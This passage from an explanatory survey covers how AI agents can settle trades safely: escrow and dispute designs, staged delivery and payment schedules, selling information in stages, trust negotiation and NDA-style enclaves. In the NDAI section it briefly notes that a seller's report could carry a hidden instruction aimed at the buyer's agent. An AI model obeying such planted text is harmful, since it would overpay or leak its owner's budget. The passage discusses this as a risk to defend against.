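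The *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes a system for refundable purchases in which the rules depend on how well delivery can be proved. If the blockchain shows the delivery, as with a digital asset, there is no challenge period. If the proof is a signed receipt, S is paid at once and B has a short time to show that the receipt is false. Freelance work, the closest match to the data report, requires B's approval or an arbiter's ruling. If S is paid before the challenge period ends, a refund needs another source of money, because S may have spent the payment or disappeared.

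Silence in a dispute can also count against the seller. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the seller has three days after a claim to produce its records, which must match hashes stored earlier. The seller loses if it produces nothing or the records don't match. Otherwise, a program applies the agreed test to the records. This prevents a seller from winning by ignoring the buyer, but a seller that did good work and lost its records will also lose the claim.

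An appeal to the same AI model is unlikely to change the verdict. In *SWE Atlas*, one model graded the same 30 answers five times and reached the same verdict each time on 99.2% of the questions, so it would probably repeat its mistakes too. An appeal should therefore include new evidence or go to a different kind of judge. In *RAILS* (2026), a design for settling trades between agents, either side can appeal with new evidence before a settlement becomes final, and a person joins the evaluators if they aren't confident enough. That person should probably judge the work before seeing the AI's verdict. In the business-analysis study, experts found 96% of the AI's scores acceptable or mainly acceptable once they saw them, although their own earlier scores had matched the AI's only moderately.

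RAILS allows a disputed case to close as "unverifiable" when no further review resolves it. B and S should decide in advance what happens to the money in that case. They could, for example, give S 60 to cover its costs and return 40 to B, though a cheating S would then try to make its work impossible to judge.

Most of these systems are still proposals. *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Circle, which issues digital dollars, plans to have AI jurors and human arbitrators review disputed work by agents before releasing payment. In October 2026, Circle's chief executive did not describe the system as live.

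### What a proof of execution proves

S can also offer technical evidence about how it produced the report. Each kind answers a narrower question than whether the work is good.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The result follows from the stated inputs by the stated calculation | A sound proof system, and a proof that S can afford and finish in time |
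| Secure enclave | The agreed program produced the result | Hardware and keys that nobody has compromised |
| Unchallenged claim | Nobody objected successfully in time | An honest challenger who is watching, can spot the error and can afford to object |

Suppose B pays S for a report by a particular AI model. An enclave can show that S used that model rather than a cheaper one, but, as with A402, it can't show that the model got its facts right. This evidence doesn't normally show how much computing S used either, so B needs a separate record of that if it pays by the hour.

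Evidence about S's general ability leaves a similar gap. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a registry that tests the abilities agents claim and records the results on a blockchain. This could help B choose a seller, but S might pass the test with one model and write B's report with another.

A proof is more useful to B if it covers the acceptance test as well as the work. If it proves that a program compared all 150 figures in the report with the latest signed records and found no mismatch, it directly establishes that part of the condition. B then doesn't need to know which model S used to collect the figures, though someone still has to judge the explanation of the ranking.

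## Splitting a deal into small deliveries and payments

B may not need an escrow or an evaluator if it buys the report in parts. S delivers one part, B checks it and makes another small payment, and either can stop if the other disappoints. Sandholm and Lesser proposed this method and worked out how to time the deliveries and payments so that neither side gains by leaving early.

### How much B should have paid at each step

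Suppose the report covers 50 buildings and S delivers it in five parts of ten buildings each. Each part is worth 28 to B and costs S 12, and B can use any part without the others. The total price is still 100.

If B leaves after receiving *k* parts, it ends up with the value of those parts minus what it has paid. If it finishes the deal, it gains 40. B does at least as well by staying if its payments so far come to at least

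*P*<sub>min</sub>(*k*) = B's value of the *k* parts + price − B's total value.

If S leaves at the same point, it ends up with B's payments minus the cost of the parts it has made. S does at least as well by staying if those payments come to no more than

*P*<sub>max</sub>(*k*) = S's cost of the *k* parts + price − S's total cost.

In the example, the limits are 28*k* − 40 and 12*k* + 40, so B must still owe at most what the missing parts are worth to B and at least what they will cost S.

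If B has paid more than *P*<sub>max</sub>(*k*), S leaves instead of making the next part. If B has paid less than *P*<sub>min</sub>(*k* + 1), B leaves as soon as that part arrives. The next delivery is therefore safe only if B's payments lie between these limits, which requires *P*<sub>min</sub>(*k* + 1) ≤ *P*<sub>max</sub>(*k*).

| Delivery | B must already have paid at least | B must have paid at most | Result |
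|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (the formula gives −12) | 40 | Safe |
| 2 | 16 | 52 | Safe |
| 3 | 44 | 64 | Safe |
| 4 | 72 | 76 | Safe |
| 5 | 100 | 88 | Fails by 12 |

### The last step

The fifth delivery fails because no later part remains to keep either agent in the deal. The shortfall of 12 is S's cost for the last part. With *n* equal parts, the shortfall is 60/*n*, or 30 with two parts and 0.60 with a hundred.

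Exit costs can close this gap. If leaving early costs B 12, perhaps in lost future business, B will still pay a final 12 after it has the whole report, so its lower limit falls by 12. An exit cost for S raises the upper limit in the same way. The two exit costs must total at least 60/*n*, compared with 60 without splitting.

If B's exit cost is 12 and S has none, the agents could use this schedule:

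| Delivery | B has paid in total | B's result if S takes the money and leaves | S's result if B takes the part and leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | −15 | +3 |
| 2 | 35 | −7 | +11 |
| 3 | 55 | +1 | +19 |
| 4 | 75 | +9 | +27 |
| 5 | 88 | +24 | +28 |

B pays the remaining 12 after the fifth delivery. B can lose at most 15, and S cannot lose anything. If B paid for the whole report in advance, it could lose 100. If S delivered the first part before any payment, S would risk 12 and B could avoid any risk. These limits don't depend on what the agents believe about each other's honesty. But B must be right about what each part is worth to it and recognise a bad part before paying for the next.

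Small steps also make it harder for S to demand more money halfway through, as Sandholm and Lesser show for their method. Suppose B has paid 35 and S threatens not to make the second part unless B pays an extra 10. If S carries out its threat, it ends up with 23 instead of 40, so B has good reason to refuse.

Dividing the report into 1,000 parts would reduce the required exit cost to 0.06, but the agents would still need some exit cost. If neither has any, the whole schedule can unravel backwards from the last step, by the same argument that rules out other direct exchanges between strangers.

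The argument requires both agents to know which step is the last. Suppose instead that B pays S 20 in advance for a part every week, with no fixed end date. S gains 8 from each honest sale and can save 12 by not delivering, but that ends the relationship. If there is always a probability *q* of another sale, the future sales are worth 8*q*/(1 − *q*) to S. This is more than 12 when *q* is above 0.6, so S then does better by delivering.

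A seller may also be willing to invest only if it can do so gradually. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, consider a buyer who can exploit the seller's investment so easily once it is made that the seller invests nothing if there is only one round. When the seller can invest gradually, there is an equilibrium in which it does invest.

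### Choosing the order of the parts

When the parts differ, their order affects how large the exit costs must be. The two payment limits imply that a delivery is safe if its cost to S is no more than the joint gain from later parts plus the two exit costs.

Suppose the report has three parts that are useful separately, one for each district of a city.

| District | Value to B | Cost to S | Joint gain |
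|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Centre | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| South | 30 | 5 | 25 |

If S delivers the parts in the order shown, exit costs of 5 are enough. The North part costs 40, which is less than the joint gain of 60 still to come from the later parts. The Centre part costs 15, which is less than the remaining gain of 25. Only the South part, which costs 5, depends on the exit costs. If S left the North part until last, the agents would need exit costs of 40.

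Sandholm and Lesser give a fast algorithm that finds a safe order if one exists, provided the parts are independent. Despotovic and Aberer use a similar method. For parts worth more to B than they cost S, their method works backwards from the final delivery. At each place, it picks the part with the largest joint gain among those cheap enough to deliver safely, because that leaves the most room for the delivery before it. The running time grows with the square of the number of parts.

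Planning is much harder if the value of one part depends on which others B already has. For example, rents may be of little use without sale prices. Twenty parts can be combined in more than a million ways, and each combination could have a different value. Sandholm and Lesser show that no algorithm can solve this version in polynomial time, so planning a large deal can take too long. A small deal may still be manageable, and treating identical parts as units of the same good greatly reduces the number of combinations.

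Sandholm's *eMediator* describes a planning tool based on this work. The buyer and seller enter their values and costs, and how much gain each would give up to protect its reputation. The tool then looks for a safe schedule with as few parts as possible. At the time, escrow companies charged about 5% of the price, or 5 for the data report, so splitting was worthwhile only if it cost less than that.

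### Accepting an unsafe step

When the exit costs are too small, the agents can still complete the deal if one of them is willing to take a risk. Despotovic and Aberer calculate when that risk is acceptable.

Suppose S has delivered four parts and B has paid 88. After delivering the fifth part, S gains 40 from the deal if B pays the last 12, and 28 if B doesn't. If *p* is the probability that B is honest, S's expected gain is 40 − 12(1 − *p*). In general, the most that the part may cost S is (*G* − *U*)/(1 − *p*), where *G* is S's gain from the completed deal and *U* is the smallest expected gain S will accept. B used the same formula to set a limit for each seller.

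Suppose S requires an expected gain of 35. If it believes B is honest with probability 0.9, the limit is 5/0.1 = 50, so S can accept a step that costs 12. At 0.5, the limit is 10, so S refuses. Without splitting, S would refuse even at 0.9, because delivering the whole report in one step would cost 60.

If S believes B will pay the last 12 with probability 0.9 but the true probability is 0.5, S's expected gain is 34 instead of 38.8. Even if B never pays it, S gains 28. But if S believes the probability is 0.5 when it is really 0.9, S may turn down the whole deal and give up an expected gain of 38.8. Once the steps are small, S can therefore lose more by trusting too little than by trusting too much.

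B could take the risk instead, by paying the full 100 before the fifth delivery. If S then left, B would end up with 12 instead of 40, a difference of 28. The possible loss is usually smaller when S takes the last risk, because the part costs S less than it is worth to B.

The agents can also share the risk. Suppose both require an expected gain of 35, S believes that B is honest with probability 0.5, and B believes that S is honest with probability 0.8. Neither will take the whole risk, since S would then expect a gain of 34 and B a gain of 34.4. But if B pays 90 before the delivery and 10 after it, S expects 35 and B expects 36.4, so both can accept.

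This method has a weakness when an agent cares only about money. Once S has received 88 and delivered four parts, it already has its gain of 40, and delivering the fifth part can only lower that gain, so a purely self-interested S would stop. Despotovic and Aberer assume that an agent accepts any plan that meets its required gain and does not look for the most profitable moment to leave. That may be true of an agent whose owner has programmed it to keep agreements.

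The formula also uses a fixed probability of honesty, although Despotovic and Aberer acknowledge that people are more inclined to defect when they have more to gain.

### Starting small with a new partner

Small early deals can help B find out what kind of partner it has. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other, choose the stakes together and can each betray the other at any time. These partners start with low stakes and raise them as they learn about each other. Watson's follow-up, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that trustworthy partners can cooperate in this way however pessimistic they are at first.

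Low stakes help only if an untrustworthy partner would rather cheat now than wait. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, point out that if the stakes are about to rise sharply, such a partner does better by behaving well until after the rise. B therefore has to choose between raising the stakes quickly and finding out early whether S is a cheat.

Suppose B buys a series of reports from S and pays for each in advance. S keeps 40% of the price as profit if it delivers and the whole price if it cheats. Once S cheats, B never buys from it again. S thinks it has a 50% chance of still operating when the next order comes. If the current price is 10, S gains 10 by cheating now. If it delivers now and plans to cheat next time, it expects to gain 4 plus half the next price.

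If the next price is 11, waiting to cheat brings S 9.5, so S cheats now and B loses only 10. If the next price is 20, waiting brings S 14, so S delivers now and cheats on the 20 later. To make this S reveal itself early, B can raise the price by at most 20% each time. Raising the price from 1 to 100 would then take 26 increases.

A more patient S is harder to detect. If it thinks it has a 90% chance of still operating, it prefers to wait unless the next price is below about 6.67, so even steady prices don't prompt it to cheat. It may stay honest as long as it expects more business. But if it learns that B plans to stop buying after one large order, it can wait for that order and keep the money.

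B can prepare for this by making sure its gains from earlier deals would cover a final loss. Suppose B gains 40% of the price whenever S delivers. If B doubles the price from 1 up to 64 and then loses 100 on a final order, its earlier gains total only 50.8. If it raises the price by 20% at a time instead, it gains about 227 before the same loss. As a rough rule, increases of no more than 40% are slow enough here for the earlier gains to cover the final loss, however patient S is. This works only if B needs all the smaller reports, because it gains nothing from reports it doesn't need.

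Sticking to a slow schedule may be difficult. Assuming that about 38% of agents are trustworthy, Hua and Watson construct several possible outcomes from the same numbers. In one, every untrustworthy agent cheats in the first period, when the stakes are low. In another, none cheats until the stakes reach their maximum in the 30th period.

The outcome with early cheating looks ideal for B but can be unstable. After one honest delivery, B would be certain that S was trustworthy and would want to move to full stakes at once. If untrustworthy sellers expected that, they would also deliver the first time and wait to cheat until the stakes were higher. B's owner can reduce this problem by fixing the schedule in the wallet or payment program, so that B cannot speed it up after a few good deliveries.

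Hua and Watson also analyse a buyer-like party that can revise its plan as it learns. The stakes still start low and rise gradually to their maximum, and cooperation remains possible even if very few agents are trustworthy. If the party could choose only between full stakes and none, it would trust no one once trustworthy agents became too rare.

Experiments with people suggest that the first stage should be small, but not tiny. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had pairs of strangers play two rounds of a game in which each player could keep some tokens or give the other three times as many. An earlier experiment with the same game had found that pairs earned most when about a third of the total stakes came in the first round. When players could choose the split themselves, they moved towards a similar one, and it raised their earnings more when they chose it than when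 a computer imposed it.

If almost all the stakes come in the second round, even a player who plans to defect loses little by cooperating in the first, so the other player learns little from that cooperation. B likewise learns little from very small test orders. These experiments involved people who played together only briefly, so B should not treat one third as the right proportion for AI agents.

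### Streamed payments

Software can make the steps much smaller with *streamed micropayments*. S delivers a continuous service, such as computing time or a data feed, and B pays for each second or each item. The agents can use a payment channel like the one in A402 so that they don't need a blockchain transaction for every payment.

Suppose B subscribes to 10,000 rent updates at 0.01 each, and each update costs S 0.006. B locks 100 in the channel and signs a new balance after each update. If B stops signing, S stops sending and has lost only 0.006. If S stops sending, B closes the channel and gets back whatever it has not signed over to S. The amounts are so small that even a tiny exit cost is enough to keep both agents in the deal.

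B can still lose more if it is slow to notice bad data. If S starts inventing rents and B checks only every thousandth update, B may pay almost 10 before it stops. If a program checks every update against a signed record, B can stop after one false update. B therefore needs to check as often as it pays, or at least cap how much it can pay between checks.

Agents can also buy each update with a separate x402 payment. This doesn't require a channel, but each purchase may have its own processing cost, which can easily exceed 0.01.

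### When splitting does not work

Splitting suits goods that are cheap to divide, and Sandholm gives information and computing services as examples. If each step costs 0.50 in fees and checking, five parts cost 2.50 but a hundred cost 50, which is more than half of the joint gain of 80. Using a hundred parts instead of five would reduce the required exit costs from 12 to 0.60, but if the agents already have exit costs of 12, the extra steps would waste money and time.

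To set the payment limits, B and S must also know each other's valuations. Despotovic and Aberer concede that agents will rarely know these exactly, though they think close estimates are possible. In the five-part schedule, a small error can make the fourth delivery unsafe too, as happens if each part costs S more than 14 instead of 12.

Suppose each part actually costs S 16. After B has paid 55 and received two parts, S would gain 23 by leaving but only 20 by finishing, so it leaves. B has paid 55 for parts worth 56, so it misses most of the gain it expected but does not lose money. The schedule fails to keep S in the deal but still limits the cost of B's mistake.

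That protection disappears if the parts have no value separately. Despotovic and Aberer give the example of a shirt, which a seller cannot usefully deliver as sleeves and buttons. If B needs all 50 buildings to make any decision, four fifths of the report may be worthless to it. S still has an incentive to continue until the last part, but B must pay 88 before that part arrives and would lose all 88 if S broke down or wanted to cause harm.

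Some goods have most of their value in one part. Suppose one part names the best building to buy and is worth 120 to B, while the other four are worth 5 each. If S delivers the valuable part first, B has little reason to pay for the rest. To prevent this, B would have to pay at least 80 in advance, but S could then leave with 80 instead of finishing for a gain of 40. S should therefore deliver that part last. This makes the first four deliveries safe, but before the last one B will have paid 88 for parts worth 20, so its exposure reaches 68.

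## Disclosing information in stages

Information is harder to trade safely than most goods because a buyer that has read it cannot give it back. Often the buyer needs to read only a small part. If the data report concludes that building 17 is the best buy, B can act on that after reading one line. The value of a part is also a poor guide to the value of the whole, since 149 of the report's figures may be useless to B and the last one decisive. Bergemann and Ottaviani (2022), in *Information markets and nonmarkets*, add that information costs almost nothing to copy once produced, and that its owner can hardly stop others from passing it on.

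### Arrow's disclosure paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot tell what information is worth until it sees it, and by then it has the information for free. Suppose S has finished the report and B doesn't know whether it is worth 140 or nothing. If B reads the report first, it already has its value and gains nothing by paying, but if B pays first, it may have bought a worthless file.

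If sellers refuse to show any of a report before selling it, the market can collapse. Suppose a good report is worth 140 to B, a bad one is worth nothing, and four in ten are good. An unseen report is then worth 0.4 × 140 = 56 to B on average. A good report costs 60 to make, so careful sellers would lose money and give up. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes how such a market can shrink until only worthless information is left.

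B could sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before reading the report. But *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) points out that S would have to watch every possible use of it and prove misuse in court. B can always say that it found building 17 by itself. An escrow with an evaluator avoids these problems if the evaluator can judge the report, which is least likely when the report's value depends on B's own plans.

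### Giving away a part to prove the rest

A seller can reveal part of what it knows and charge for the rest. Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, work out when this convinces a buyer. In their model, two rival firms are trying to complete an innovation, and a seller has know-how that would raise their chances. A firm that succeeds alone earns a prize, but if both succeed, competition leaves them with nothing. No court can establish who told whom what, so a contract can depend only on whether the buyer earns the prize. The seller also puts up a deposit, which it loses if the buyer earns nothing.

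Let α be each firm's chance of success without the seller, θ its chance with all of the seller's know-how, Π the prize and *L* the deposit. In the equilibrium that is best for the seller, it first gives both firms enough know-how to raise their chances to

*r* = *L*/Π + (1 − *L*/(αΠ))θ.

The firms then bid for the rest. Suppose α is 0.2, θ is 0.6 and the prize is 1,000.

| Seller's deposit | Chance of success after the free part | Seller's expected gain |
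|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.6 | Almost 0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 200 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 400 |

With a deposit of 50 from the seller, the winning firm agrees to pay the seller 450 if it earns the prize and keeps the deposit if it doesn't. It succeeds alone with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the seller expects 0.3 × 450 − 0.7 × 50 = 100.

A seller that knows less gains nothing by pretending to know more. If its know-how is worth only 0.4, it cannot give away 0.5. If its know-how is worth 0.5, it could give away all of it and hope the firms mistake it for a sample. The winner would then succeed alone with probability 0.25, so the seller would expect to earn 0.25 × 450 − 0.75 × 50 = 75, the same as it earns by disclosing the amount that fits its type. Without a deposit, the bluff would pay, so a seller with no money has to give away nearly everything to be believed.

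Free figures for ten buildings therefore prove only that S has those ten. The sample is evidence about the other forty because S also stakes money on the result. This protection is expensive because both firms can use the free part without paying, and in the example even an honest seller loses its deposit 70% of the time. S also needs a reliable record of what the buyer earned.

In a model by Anton and Yao, a seller reveals all its information to one firm and still gets paid, because the seller could otherwise tell the firm's rival. The seller therefore keeps some leverage after full disclosure, but only while the rival doesn't have the information and the information is worth more to a firm that has it alone.

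### Selling information in paid stages

In *Selling Information*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) consider a firm that might hire an agent for a project but doesn't know whether the agent is competent. The agent can prove its competence, but the firm then has no reason to pay for the proof. Hörner and Skrzypacz show that the agent can do best by giving away part of the proof and selling the rest bit by bit.

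Suppose agent B gains 100 by hiring a competent agent S and loses 100 by hiring an incompetent one. If B thinks both are equally likely, hiring S blindly is worth 0 on average. With a conclusive test, B would hire S only if S is competent, which is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average, so B would pay at most 50 for the test. S can't enforce payment afterwards, so it has to ask for the money in advance, but then an incompetent S can collect the 50 too.

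S can instead start with an easier test, which a competent agent always passes and an incompetent one passes three times in seven. A pass raises B's estimate that S is competent to 70%, which makes hiring S worth 40 on average. B expects S to pass five times in seven, so the easier test is worth 28.6 to B. If S passes, the conclusive test raises the value of B's decision from 40 to 70, so B pays another 30.

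| | Competent S collects | Incompetent S collects on average |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 50 | 50 |
| Two tests | 58.6 | 41.4 |

B pays 50 on average either way, but more of it goes to competent agents, because only those that pass reach the second payment. With more and smaller tests, a competent S can collect up to about 69, which is less than the 100 it is worth to B. Hörner and Skrzypacz likewise find that the agent captures only part of the value, and that a third party would let it extract the maximum.

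Disclosing some information for free makes sense if B starts out more doubtful. If B's estimate is 25%, B will pay nothing for a test that can raise it only to 50%, because hiring S would still gain B nothing on average. S should give that test away, since B will pay up to 50 for a conclusive test once its estimate reaches 50%, but only 25 before then.

If B stops paying, S stops testing, so neither side risks more than one stage at a time. As with goods delivered in parts, the arrangement is weakest at the last stage, unless S loses nothing by giving the final test.

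### When staging costs the buyer more

A seller can also exploit a buyer's wrong belief by selling information in stages. In *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement*, Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025) prove that staging raises the seller's expected revenue when buyer and seller start from different estimates, but not when they start from the same ones.

In their example, scaled up here, B gains 100 if it chooses correctly between two actions. B is 90% sure which is right, so full information is worth only 10 to B. S thinks each action is equally likely to be right. S first offers a free test. If B's choice is wrong, the test always casts doubt on it, and if B's choice is right, the test does so one time in nine. After a doubtful result, B is only 50% sure and will pay 50 for the full answer.

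B thinks the test will cast doubt 20% of the time, so it expects to pay 10 on average. If S's estimate is correct, the test casts doubt five times in nine, and B pays 27.8 on average, almost three times what it expected. This happens even though B agreed to each step and never overpaid by its own estimate at the time. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez conclude that a ban on free samples can protect buyers. B can also set a budget for the whole series before it accepts the first free part.

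Sellers have to be careful too, because even a price can give information away. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (2012) notes that a buyer that has not committed itself can learn from the price and then refuse to pay. If S asks for 100 when building 17 is a bargain and 20 when it isn't, B can find out whether it's a bargain by asking for the price. S should therefore set its price before looking at the result, or make B commit its money first.

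### Five disclosures at 20 each

Suppose B buys the finished report in five parts and pays 20 before each. If every part is worth 28 by itself, B's exposure never exceeds 20. That exposure can be much higher if one decisive part is worth 120 and the other four only 5 each, as in the earlier example.

| B has just paid for | B's exposure if all parts are worth 28 | B's exposure if the decisive part comes last |
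|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Part 2 | 12 | 35 |
| Part 3 | 4 | 50 |
| Part 4 | 0 | 65 |
| Part 5 | 0 | 80 |

If the decisive part comes first, B can stop there, and S collects only 20 for a report that cost it 60.

When S sells information, often only S knows which part is valuable, and telling B may give the answer away. B then can't plan the payments around that part, as B usually can with physical goods (see the schedules for divisible goods). S can also arrange the parts so that the first four look promising and the fifth adds nothing. Equal payments cap B's loss at one payment, but only if B can check that each part is worth having without the next. If a report has one decisive part, B should pay for that part through an escrow or a contingent payment and buy only the rest in stages.

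### Releasing credentials one at a time

Before B and S trade at all, each may want to know something about the other that the other would prefer not to tell a stranger. *Automated trust negotiation* handles this by exchanging *credentials*, digitally signed statements such as a business licence. Yu, Winslett and Seamons, in *Interoperable Strategies in Automated Trust Negotiation*, explain that each side has rules for what a stranger must disclose before it can get a given service or credential. A negotiation over a sample of the data report might go like this:

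1. B asks for the sample. S shows samples only to licensed property investors.
2. B shows its licence only to members of a data sellers' association, so it asks S for proof of membership.
3. S shows its membership credential to anybody who asks, so it sends it.
4. B sends its licence.
5. S sends the sample.

After step 3, S has revealed only its membership. After step 4, S knows everything on B's licence and can still refuse to send the sample. Each agent should therefore disclose its least sensitive credentials first and consider, before each disclosure, whether it could accept the deal ending there.

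If S shows its membership only to licensed investors, the negotiation deadlocks at step 3. Both agents qualify, but neither may show its credential first. *Privacy enhanced automated trust negotiation* lists this as one way traditional negotiation fails unnecessarily. It can also fail because an agent must show a whole credential or none of it, so B cannot show its licence number without its home address. B may also have to reveal an exact figure when S only needs to know that the figure is high enough.

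In *Automated Trust Negotiation Using Cryptographic Credentials*, Li, Li and Winsborough use cryptography to deal with such failures. One technique lets B encrypt its licence so that only a member of the association can read it. B can then send the licence first without revealing it to an outsider, which breaks the deadlock.

An agent can also leak information without sending a credential. Suppose S asks whether B works for a bank. If B replies "show me your membership first", S can guess that the answer is yes, since an agent with nothing to protect would have said no. B can prevent this by giving the same reply whether or not it works for a bank. An agent that sends every credential its rules allow often reveals more than the deal requires. Sending only what the other side requests reveals less, but the requests show what each side cares about.

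### Proving a claim without showing the data

Before starting work, S may want to know that B can pay 100. If B shows its account, S sees a balance of 5,000 and may raise the price. B can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show only that the balance is at least 100.

B's bank first signs a sealed record of the balance, which B cannot alter and S cannot read. Suppose the balance is 137. B subtracts 100 and writes the remaining 37 in binary, as 100101. B then proves to S that each digit is a 0 or a 1 and that the number they form equals the sealed balance minus 100, without revealing the digits. A negative number cannot be written this way, so the balance must be at least 100.

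S learns one fact, but several such facts can reveal B's exact balance. If B answers whether it has at least 500, then at least 250 or 750, and S keeps halving the range, ten answers are enough to find any whole balance from 0 to 999. B should prove only what the agreed price requires and refuse further questions. Like the balance check in x402, the proof doesn't reserve the money, so S still needs an escrow.

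S can use the same method to prove things about its report, but Stephenson and colleagues see two limits. First, the buyer may not know what to ask. In their example, a buyer looking for a forklift gets proof that the item lifts 10,000 pounds and uses little fuel, and then receives an elephant. Second, the proven fact may be valuable even without the rest of the information. During the Second World War, rival programmes would have learned which path to follow just from confirmation that a nuclear chain reaction had worked. Likewise, if S proves that one of the 50 buildings is selling at half its value, B learns that the building is worth searching for, even if B never buys the report.

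### Inspection inside an enclave

Stephenson and colleagues propose letting B's agent see everything but carry nothing away. They call the arrangement an *NDAI agreement*, an NDA that AI agents carry out inside a secure enclave. Applied to the data report, it works as follows:

1. S gives the report to its agent, and B gives its own agent a budget.
2. Both agents enter the enclave, where S's agent shows B's agent the report.
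3. The agents bargain. B's agent makes an offer within its budget or leaves.
4. If both accept, the enclave releases the report to B and the payment to S.
5. If either leaves or time runs out, the enclave deletes the report and the conversation, and B keeps its money.

In the model, an invention is worth ω to the buyer, and the seller can earn a share α<sub>0</sub> of that value without the buyer. If the two deal directly, the buyer can take whatever the seller discloses without paying for it. The seller therefore discloses nothing and earns α<sub>0</sub>ω, and the buyer earns nothing.

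Inside the enclave, the agents split the gain from trade equally, so the seller receives a share of

θ = (1 + α<sub>0</sub>)/2.

(This θ is a share of the value, unrelated to the know-how in Anton and Yao's model.) Suppose the report is worth 140 to B, and S could earn 60 by selling it elsewhere. Then α<sub>0</sub> is 60/140, θ is 5/7 and the price is 100. B gains 40, and S gets 100 instead of 60. Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the agents judge correctly and the enclave is secure enough, there is only one equilibrium, in which S discloses everything and B buys at this price.

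#### When B's agent misjudges the report

Real agents make mistakes. If B's agent offers too little, S's agent refuses and both lose the deal. If it offers too much, B overpays, but only up to its budget. Suppose the agent mistakes a worthless report for one worth 500. Without a cap, it would pay 5/7 of that, or about 357, but a budget of 100 limits B's loss to 100.

Stephenson and colleagues calculate how large the agent's errors can be before the buyer stops gaining on average. They assume that inventions are worth anything from 0 to 1, that the seller's share is 0.6 and that the agent's offer is too high or too low by a random amount. Without a cap, the buyer's average gain disappears once errors can reach 0.4. If the buyer caps its payment at 0.6, the correct price for the best possible invention, the gain disappears only once errors can reach 0.6. Many deals still fail, because every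 offer that is too low is refused.

The assumption that errors are random is optimistic, because S chooses what B's agent reads. S can write a report that exploits the agent's weaknesses or contains a hidden instruction, and the errors would then nearly always favour S. The cap would still limit B's loss, but the calculation of average gains would no longer apply, so B should choose a budget it can afford to lose on a worthless report.

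#### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

To avoid relying on one enclave, S can split the report's key among enclaves run by different companies, so that no single company can open it. Stephenson and colleagues estimate how valuable a secret could be before the companies would rather steal it. In their example, five companies each hold a piece and any three can rebuild the secret. They assume a 4.4% chance that somebody detects a theft by three companies, and that each thief would then lose $7.5 billion, its share of the future profits from such services. If the secret is worth ω, theft doesn't pay as long as

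0.956 × ω/3 ≤ 0.044 × $7.5 billion,

which puts the limit at roughly $1 billion.

Stephenson and colleagues call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the result depends heavily on them. A theft might cost a company far less than its whole business. One penalty may also have to deter the theft of thousands of secrets at once, so the limit applies to their total value, as it does with an evaluator's bond. An outside hacker doesn't care what the companies lose. The researchers recommend further protection against physical access.

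Even a secure enclave can leak information through its output. Suppose B programs its agent to reject every report, but to wait 17 seconds first if building 17 is the best one. B can then tell from the delay which building is best, without paying. The enclave should release every result at a fixed time and reveal nothing about rejected offers.

### Committing to forget

Unlike a person, a program might be able to agree to forget a report after reading it. Schlegel and Sun call this ability *conditional recall* and study it by imagining a pill that erases chosen memories. In game theory, an *information set* is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart. Taking the pill merges some of these sets, so the player can no longer act on the difference between them. The other players can see that the pill has been taken, which matters because S will show B the report only if S knows that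 B will forget it.

With this ability, B could put 100 in escrow, read the report and then decide whether to keep it. If B keeps the report, S gets the 100. If B rejects it, B first forgets the contents and then gets its money back. B gains 40 by keeping a good report and nothing by rejecting it, so it has no reason to lie about the report's quality. B still remembers that it rejected a report from S, and can avoid S next time.

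NDAI agreements and conditional recall both need a secure enclave, but they differ in where copies must be deleted. In an NDAI agreement, the report stays inside the enclave until the deal is done, so only the enclave has to delete it. If B's ordinary agent reads the report and promises to forget it, B also has to erase the agent's notes, logs and any backups. S can't check that B has erased them unless the agent runs entirely inside an enclave. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that a computational agent could keep hidden copies, and that researchers have extracted data from enclaves by observing timing and memory use.

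Neither method erases copies that existed beforehand. Schlegel and Sun suggest that a buyer could require the seller to forget the information as well, so that the seller can't sell it again. For the data report, this works only if S made the report inside the enclave and never sent a copy to its owner.

#### What bargaining reveals

Forgetting can also stop agents from using what they learn about each other's valuations. Schlegel and Sun describe a shop that sells the same item to the same customer on two days. The customer's valuation is the same on both days and, in round numbers, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

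If the shop remembers the customer, it charges 30 on the first day. The next day it charges 60 to a customer who bought, because buying revealed a high valuation, and 30 to one who refused. Only customers with a valuation of at least 60 buy on the first day, since the others would rather hide their interest. The shop earns 45 on average over the two days. If it forgets the customer, it charges 50 each day and earns 50 on average.

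The seller gains by forgetting, but the customer's average gain falls from 32.5 to 25, so B should not assume that a forgetful seller benefits it. If the seller does remember, B's purchases, refusals and counteroffers help the seller set the next price. B reveals less if it gives its agent only a maximum price for the current deal and uses separate agents, with no shared history, for separate deals.

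These theoretical results assume agents that calculate perfectly. An LLM agent might also reveal its budget when a counterparty asks in a friendly way, and once the counterparty has heard the number, it would not help for the agent to forget it.

### What remains exposed after the sale

Once B has the report, it can sell copies. Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2022) show in *Reselling Information* how much this can cost the seller, S. Suppose the report is worth 140 to each of two buyers, B and C. If neither can resell it and each splits the gain equally with S, S earns 70 from each.

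If buyer B can resell the information, B and the original seller, S, compete to sell it to the other buyer, C. C loses little by waiting for a better offer, but a seller who waits may lose the sale to the other. When chances to trade come quickly, the price C pays falls almost to zero. B foresees this and would rather wait to be the second buyer, so S may earn almost nothing from B either.

S can do better by refusing to sell to C until B has bought. B then gains nothing by waiting and pays 70. S can do better still with a *prepayment*. It first charges one buyer 70 for the right to buy second, then sells the report to the other for 70. The buyer that prepaid can then get a copy for almost nothing. S earns 140, as much as if nobody could resell, without a court or a licence.

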